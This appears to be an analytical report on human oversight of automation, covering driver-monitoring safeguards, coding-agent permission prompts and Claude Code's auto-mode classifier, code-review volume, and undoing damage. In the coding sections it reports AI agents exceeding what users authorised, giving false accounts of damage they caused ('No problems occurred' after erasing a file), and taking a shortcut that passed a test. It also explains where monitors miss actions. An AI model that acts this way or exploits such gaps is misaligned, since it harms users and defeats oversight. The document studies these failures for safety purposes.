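A lockout could give drivers a stronger reason to pay attention than a reminder does, because they lose use of the system instead of just hearing an alert. It might also make them try harder to fool the sensors. The IIHS results concern reminders, so they do not show which effect is greater. A carmaker could find out from its own records by comparing how often drivers got warnings before and after a lockout, ideally using similar drivers who had not been locked out as a comparison group.

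Designers can also keep drivers involved without any alert. Some systems share the steering and let the driver make small corrections, while others resist or switch off when the driver steers. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose system shared the steering were more inclined to take an active role. Research cited by NTSB suggests this may be because a system that yields easily to the driver keeps to the lane less precisely, and the driver can feel this and relies on it less. Shared steering works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it conflicts with the hands-free driving that carmakers advertise.

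### Safeguard ratings

IIHS also rates how well Level 2 systems guard against misuse. Its testers check whether the car monitors both gaze and hands, combines visible and audible alerts, and slows to a stop if the driver does not respond. They also look at steering, lane changes and whether the automation works with emergency braking switched off. IIHS lists 14 systems, of which it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor:

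| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor |

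The other eight systems were all rated poor overall. No system was rated good for driver monitoring, and only Ford's two systems were rated acceptable. BlueCruise was rated poor overall partly because drivers could use it with emergency braking switched off.

The good rating for BlueCruise's reminders covers the car model that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Alerts can be loud and well timed once they start, but may never start if the driver glances up every few seconds. A good rating for reminders therefore does not prove that the car will detect ordinary distraction.

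The ratings are also becoming dated. They first appeared in March 2024, and in January 2026 the list still contained the same 14 systems, in cars from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that the tested Tesla software was older than the December 2023 recall. A maker can quickly improve or weaken its reminders while the published rating stays the same.

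### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars in the countries that apply it to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. The car must give distinct warnings if the driver seems disengaged, and come to a complete stop if the driver does not respond.

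The design must also discourage anything drivers are not allowed to do in an ordinary car, so a system that tolerated texting would be unlikely to get approval. UNECE's reason is that drivers rely too much on good systems, and it also warns against misleading terms in advertising. In an IIHS survey cited by NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the maker.

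The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD (Supervised) under this regulation in April 2026. According to Popa, this followed 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. The quiz could help drivers understand the system, but it is unlikely to keep them attentive months later. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. The Dutch assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how the company showed that its drivers stay engaged.

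### The argument that assistance prevents more crashes than it causes

Carmakers reply that a Level 2 system never gets tired or drunk, and that it may prevent more crashes than inattentive supervision causes. This is possible even if many drivers supervise badly, because people also get distracted when they drive without it. Tesla makes the strongest version of this claim. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that Musk and other executives have cited statistics that they say prove FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla's comparison exaggerates the system's safety, and IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

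A simple comparison of crash rates with and without these systems can mislead because people use them mostly where driving is easy. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per million kilometres on motorways and four times on city streets. If 90% of the assisted kilometres but only 40% of the manual ones are on motorways, assisted cars will have 1.3 crashes per million kilometres and manual ones 2.8. The system will appear to cut the risk by more than half.

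A fair comparison would need kilometres and crashes by type of road, weather, age of car and type of driver. It should define a crash the same way on both sides and include crashes that happen shortly after the system switches off. Some crashes may also be missing from the published figures. In a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office, senators point out that no data arrive from some crashes, reportedly including fatal ones, so the figures may undercount the most serious. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an internet forum that Ford staff monitored.

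Even a fair comparison of cars with and without assistance would not justify weaker reminders, because it would not show how weakening them affects safety. If FSD prevents many crashes, an attentive driver should still prevent some of the rest. Weaker reminders might be justified if strict ones annoyed drivers so much that they switched off a system that was protecting them.

Makers could test this directly, since they change reminders by software update. They could give a stricter version to a random half of their cars first, then compare crashes over all driving, including driving with the system switched off. If the existing version has one crash per million kilometres and the stricter one prevents a fifth of them, each group would have to drive about 350 million kilometres for a reliable result (80% power at the 5% significance level). With half a million cars in each group, that is 700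 kilometres per car. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so a difference in deaths would take far longer to detect.

Regulators would still need data they can check. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose adding data on partial automation to the US rules but dropped the plan in 2025.

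## Permission prompts in coding agents

A developer who gets a permission prompt, like the driver of a Level 2 car, has working controls and the authority to use them, but is under much less time pressure. This should make the developer a much better fallback than the driver, as long as they still read the prompts and understand what they are approving.

### From the proposed command to the click

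Most of the published evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent proposes a command, for example one that runs a project's tests. The software around the agent then pauses and shows the user a short description and the exact command. Anthropic's documentation gives an example with four possible answers:

- approve the command once;
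- approve it and stop asking about commands like it;
- approve it and switch to automatic checking;
- refuse.

A user who refuses a permission request can give a reason, and the agent then continues the task another way. If the user gives no reason, the agent normally stops.

When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the agent saves an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets it run matching commands in that project without a prompt, including in later sessions. Users can also write allow-rules themselves, along with rules that always require a prompt or always block a command. A narrow allow-rule might cover a single test command, while a broad one might cover every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written.

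Users can also change the mode for the whole session:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the project folder |
| Plan | Investigates and writes a plan, but leaves the code alone until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Whatever an automatic check allows |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

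Anthropic advises developers to bypass permissions only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage. Many users bypass them more widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they had nearly the same effect.

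*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. These reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail, because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents an accident.

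### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove it, because if only one command in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to say no when a question comes up rarely and concerns something they care about. But developers may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, while preference seldom affects whether they let the agent run the tests. We therefore can't infer from the gap between 3% and 39% how many dangerous commands users approve.

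*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub over seven months. They reviewed finished changes, not individual commands. They approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise.

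Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who were only learning to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. I find this argument less convincing than the data. Reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers had no measure of that.

Developers themselves report both careful reading and fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one description of how they handle requests:

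| What practitioners said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than reported. Their answers still suggest that many developers save their attention for requests that look risky. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another, with three hours left before a deadline, said they would not read anything. Reading selectively is sensible, but it works only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

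Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A tool that learned from a tired developer's clicks might stop requesting permission for the actions the developer had approved without reading.

Refusing can also achieve less than the developer intends. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer could not tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. Such workarounds are often useful, as when an agent can finish a task without opening a confidential file. But a developer who refuses one command may mean to rule out the whole approach, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let them specify that.

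### The planted-command study

To find out whether people read permission prompts, researchers have to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

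The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

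Requiring approval from both the check and the tester for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. These testers would have added almost nothing to the check, because they approved 110 of the 116 commands it missed.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts from their normal work, or may never have thought safety was part of the task.

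The study's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something. A developer whose customer database is at stake may read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the average can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven dangerous commands or whether one person in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. In the second case, an employer could give the most sensitive work to the people who read the prompts.

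The decline from 17% to 5% has a similar weakness, because the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw the planted command. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach a fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

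Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. It says business customers who adopted automatic checking produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But none of these limitations makes it likely that ordinary users catch most dangerous commands. Even if developers were three times as vigilant with their own projects, they would still miss almost 60% of them.

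### How automatic checking became the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions would start in auto mode from the following week. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan, except for organisations that use a configuration for US health-privacy rules. Users can switch back to manual mode with a keystroke.

In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. It compares each action with what the user asked for and with a list of things to block, such as irreversible deletions and sending private data elsewhere. Routine edits inside the project don't need this review. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software refuses the action if the check doesn't reach a verdict. This refusal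 plays the same role as a minimum risk manoeuvre in a car, but it is much easier to provide because stopping a program doesn't obstruct traffic.

The developer remains a fallback for the automatic check. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Bainbridge's argument applies here too, because the developer may not have seen a prompt for hours and has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the check blocks. A sudden prompt could attract more attention than the hundredth in a row, but the 1,053-tester study doesn't cover this case.

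In March, before the change, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported a less favourable result. The check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than an employee had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the employee had agreed to. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

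That result reflects a compromise between safety and interruptions. A strict, fast filter runs first, followed by a more careful review of whatever it flags. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it also flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The review cut false alarms to 0.4%. For a developer whose agent takes 200 ordinary actions a day, that means fewer than one mistaken block instead of 17. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return, because users who are constantly interrupted tend to turn their protection off.

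The 17% is not directly comparable with the 11% the check missed in the August study. The planted commands in that study were clearly dangerous, whereas the March cases came from agents that overstepped while trying to be helpful. Anthropic collected the March cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so at least some employees were reading their prompts. The collection leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed and therefore can't show how the check handles them.

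Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison draws on real projects, but users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

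### Whether this removes a human fallback

The new default, auto mode, can look like it removes a human fallback, because a program now approves the risky actions that a person used to approve. Anthropic wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. New users who start in auto mode may also never get into the habit of reading commands.

The other view is that there was no working fallback to remove, because a developer who approves 97% of prompts and stops about one planted danger in seven is a fallback in name only. In the quarter of sessions that started with prompts off, nobody was approving commands, so a check that misses 11% or 17% is a large improvement.

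The evidence supports this second view for the typical user, but not for a careful developer working on something important. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". This advice relies on users to recognise a high-stakes task in advance and remember to change the mode. A rule that always requires a prompt is more dependable, because it still applies in auto mode. A team could write one for every command that touches its live database, so that developers would see only a few prompts and have good reason to read them.

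Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protects users even when both they and the check make mistakes, although an agent with less access can do less work.

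The switch to auto mode also affects what a company can truthfully write in its documents. A policy stating that "a developer approves every action" was already misleading when the developer clicked without reading, and it is false in auto mode. An accurate policy would name the automatic check as the first safeguard and list the actions that still need a person's approval.

### Why asking more often can make review less safe

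If people get worse with every prompt, an unnecessary prompt has a cost beyond the seconds it takes, because it uses up attention that a later, dangerous command may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. Let ℓ be the number of prompts a person has reviewed so far, and r(ℓ) the chance that the person stops a dangerous action at that point. Then

r(ℓ) = max( r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C) )

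C, the person's capacity, is the number of prompts they can review before their performance begins to fall. Each further prompt lowers performance by the slope s until it reaches the floor r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, a person stops every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, and ten of them are dangerous. An automatic check ranks the actions by risk and asks the person about the riskiest ones, while the rest run without a prompt. The ranking is good but not perfect, so the last dangerous actions turn up only when the person gets many prompts. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the prompts, the model gives these results:

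| Prompts per day | Dangerous actions among them | Stopped by the person | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

With 10 prompts, the check lets five dangerous actions run without asking. With 100, it asks about every dangerous action, but the tired person approves almost half of them. Asking about everything is therefore nearly as dangerous as asking about only ten actions, and the safest number of prompts is in between.

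Turan's own simulation, which used 125 deliberately difficult actions, produced the same pattern. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when asking about all of them. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to ask about 72% of the actions.

The benefit depends on how well the check ranks the actions. If it chose 25 of the 100 actions at random, the person would see only 2.5 dangerous ones on average and could stop no more than that. Asking about all 100 would be safer, because the person would stop 5.2. A company that wants to reduce prompts therefore has to show that the prompts it removes are for safe actions.

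People may not agree on which actions are safe. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer classed 87 actions as safe and the cautious one only 45. These opinions are simulated, but human colleagues could plausibly disagree just as much about whether an agent may install a new software package.

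The fatigue curve is also an assumption, as Turan acknowledges, and a generous one. It assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. If a person stopped 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, asking about all 100 actions in the example would stop 1.1 of the ten dangerous ones, and asking about only the riskiest 25 would stop 1.4. More than eight would get through either way. Reducing the number of prompts helps only if people read the remaining ones.

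An experiment with real people, though not designed to test the model, gives it little support. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

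People who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For another group, an automatic check handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked slightly fewer of the seven, 53.9%. Eighteen prompts in little more than two minutes may not be enough to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. It does show that a check can flag every action that goes too far and still provide weak protection if the person approves almost half of them.

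A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since nearly everyone in all three groups was happy for the assistant to phone the airport. Still, writing their own rules did not make people stricter when the assistant asked for approval.

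### Fewer and better prompts

AI developers, researchers and governments increasingly agree that people can't approve every step of a long task, and they recommend keeping human approval for particular points. Singapore's government framework for AI agents, for example, lists four: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

Toolmakers can reduce the number of permission prompts in several ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, and agents that run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a command can reach. Anthropic reports that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on whether someone set up the sandbox correctly.

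Companies can also send only the sensitive actions to a person. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that did this. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions, and the rest went to a colleague through the company's chat system. This could also make problems more likely to be noticed, because someone who isn't in the middle of the coding task has less reason to approve a request without checking it.

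The remaining prompts need to give the user enough information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has built the file from the full invoice data, which nobody could discover from an ordinary prompt, however carefully they read it.

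The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Approved forbidden requests | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
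| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People clearly made fewer bad approvals when they had more information. Linking the steps may help more than a plain log, but the difference between these two versions could be due to chance. Both versions also led people to refuse a few more harmless requests.

Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of the forbidden requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different tasks, and the volunteers also had an easier job. They only had to judge requests, for about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were bad. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert, so the better prompts would probably catch a smaller share of bad requests in daily use than in the experiment.

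Detailed prompts also take twice as long to read, at 33 seconds each. A hundred a day would take 55 minutes, which few developers would tolerate, but ten would take less than six minutes. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only if something else, such as a sandbox or an automatic check, handles the routine actions first.

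## What reviewers of AI work can see and undo

A developer who doesn't read permission prompts can still watch the agent at work, review the finished code before it goes into the product, and reverse a mistake afterwards. The protection these checks give depends on what the tool displays, how much work there is to review, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### A display change that hid file names

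Coding agents begin most tasks by reading and searching files. Claude Code used to list each file name and search pattern. In early 2026 Anthropic replaced these lists with summaries such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern", and users who wanted the names had to switch to a more detailed view.

Users objected in a long online discussion that February. A chief technology officer wrote that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of the business. From the first few file names, this user could see whether the agent had started in the right place and, if it had, safely turn to something else. Another user asked what anyone could do with the information that the agent had read two files. The change was worse for a user who relied on a screen reader, which speaks text aloud. The summary contained too little information, while the detailed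 view added whole files and transcripts that a sighted person could skip.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that the old display no longer suited agents. When Anthropic first released the tool, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and users complained that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it. But he conceded that it "missed the mark for a subset of our users", and Anthropic changed the detailed view to show file names without most of the other output.

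Cherny is right that nobody can read everything an agent does in a day. But most users could prefer a quieter screen and still miss more mistakes because of it, so their preference doesn't show whether the change was safe. File names are short, and they appear early, when redirecting the agent is still easy. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the description of an unofficial patch that restores them, Claude Code already had the names and discarded them when it collapsed the line. Anthropic soon began showing the name of the current file while the agent read it, but a user who looked away for a few seconds would still miss it. The rival tool Cursor lost its file names in a similar way, and a reply in the support forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* called this a probable regression for the team to fix.

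Claude Code also stopped displaying the model's written reasoning by default. Cherny said that "most people don't look at it", that hiding it made the tool faster, and that users could turn it back on. Some users had relied on the reasoning to intervene, for example when the agent wrote that it needed to check several things and then didn't. But written reasoning is weaker evidence than a list of files, because it may not match what the agent does.

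The same problem affects the summary an agent writes at the end of a task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In cases where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% of the time it gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A summary is therefore more dependable if the software compiles it from a record of the agent's actions.

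Many coding tools also have a button that accepts all of an agent's changes at once, which can be reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a form of batch review in which the agent finishes one logical unit of work and the user then examines all its changes together, because related changes are easier to judge side by side. But the button works the same whether or not the user has read the changes, so a single click can accept 3,000 unread lines.

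### What biologists needed to see

An AI system can use a wrong method and still produce a result that looks correct. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group.

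That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. If three flies moved at 8, 12 and 16 mm/s, for example, the second fly's speed would match the average of 12. If they moved at 8, 9 and 19 mm/s, the average would still be 12, but the second fly's speed would be 9. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

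Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can shift every label by one frame without causing an error or making the graph look implausible. The lead researcher had a check for bigger mistakes. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so their curves on a graph should rise and fall in opposition. This check takes seconds and shows whether the agent is plotting the right thing, but it would not necessarily reveal a one-frame shift.

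A complete log would contain the evidence of such mistakes, but it may be too long to be useful. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to produce a one-line answer, and reading them all would take about half an hour. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that matter for the task while the user can still act on them. A line stating how many flies went into the average would have exposed the first mistake immediately.

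A designer has to anticipate a mistake to choose a cue for it. The laboratory was testing agents on purpose, and its scientists had time to investigate. The cases therefore show how a wrong method can pass a check of the output, but not how often this happens in ordinary research.

### More code than reviewers can read

A colleague usually reviews each pull request before its code changes are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

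The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median length of a pull request also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start:

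| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers continued to read carefully. The number of pull requests with comments rose slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. But almost all the additional work was approved without comment or got no human review. Approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, since a good change may not need any. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests checked by AI review programs rose from about 19% to 84%.

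Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, because a company constantly breaking its product would have had to revert far more changes. It is much weaker evidence that the missing human reviews were unnecessary.

A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall grew to 1.8 times. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is evidence against a surge in obvious mistakes. But security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take much longer to cause problems.

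The study also had no comparison group of similar changes randomly assigned to careful human review, so it can't show what reviewers would have caught. The company could find out by having experienced developers review a random sample of the unreviewed changes. If they reviewed 300 and found no serious defects, the true rate of serious defects would probably be below 1%.

AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. So special trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to explain the decline in human review. A simpler explanation is that there was too much code of every kind to review.

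Studies of open-source projects have found very different rates of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of the difference. Among "fleet operators", the group with the least review, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

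Reviewers are also using AI to cope with the volume. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. AI can direct reviewers to the difficult parts, but a reviewer who reads only the AI's explanation has the same problem as a user who reads only the agent's summary.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output. Anthropic's Claude Code team appears to do something similar. According to Willison, people still review critical changes to the product, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". This seems a better use of limited attention than requiring people to approve every change, provided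 the team correctly identifies which changes are critical.

### Teachers and clinicians

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to make mistakes and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops studied how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

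Clinicians review AI-drafted replies to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a 16-week trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. Clinicians therefore wrote nearly everything themselves in about three quarters of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similar results in other pilots, where few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all who did edited them before sending.

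This much rewriting is reassuring, because clinicians who compose their own reply have to think about the patient's question. But the amount of rewriting doesn't measure how many errors they catch. A doctor could rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose in the next sentence. Drafts that need less editing would save more time, and doctors would then be reviewing replies rather than writing them.

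A pleasant style makes errors harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals judged replies by doctors and by the older model GPT-3.5. They rated the model's replies as significantly more empathetic and readable, but not significantly more accurate. A reader who assumes that well-written replies are accurate would therefore trust the model too much.

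Human review can still work well. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to find than wrong words, because the reviewer has to remember what should be there. The same is true of a security check missing from a program, or flies left out of an average.

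### How much damage people can undo

If reviewers can't stop every mistake, the next best protection is to reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how often this fails. Of its 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote or altered files in 44% of these, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the outcome was known, it was:

| Could the user recover? | Share of reports |
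|---|---|
| Easily | 31% |
| With substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Only partly | 17% |
| Not at all | 23% |

People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower than the share in these reports. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but one in ten found out later. Across all 290 reports, inadequate user review contributed to 105, compared with 218 for weaknesses in the software around the model and 168 for the model's own behaviour. Many reports had more than one cause.

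A simple calculation shows why undo matters so much when review is weak. If c is the share of harmful actions that a person stops in advance and u is the share of the rest that someone can fully reverse, then

share that causes lasting harm = (1 − c) × (1 − u)

Suppose a user stops one harmful action in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, and can reverse 60% of the rest. About 34% of all harmful actions would then cause lasting harm. Doubling the user's catch rate would reduce this to 29%, while raising the reversible share to 80% would reduce it to 17%. Reversibility helps less if nobody notices the damage in time, and an undo function can't reverse some harms, such as a leaked password.

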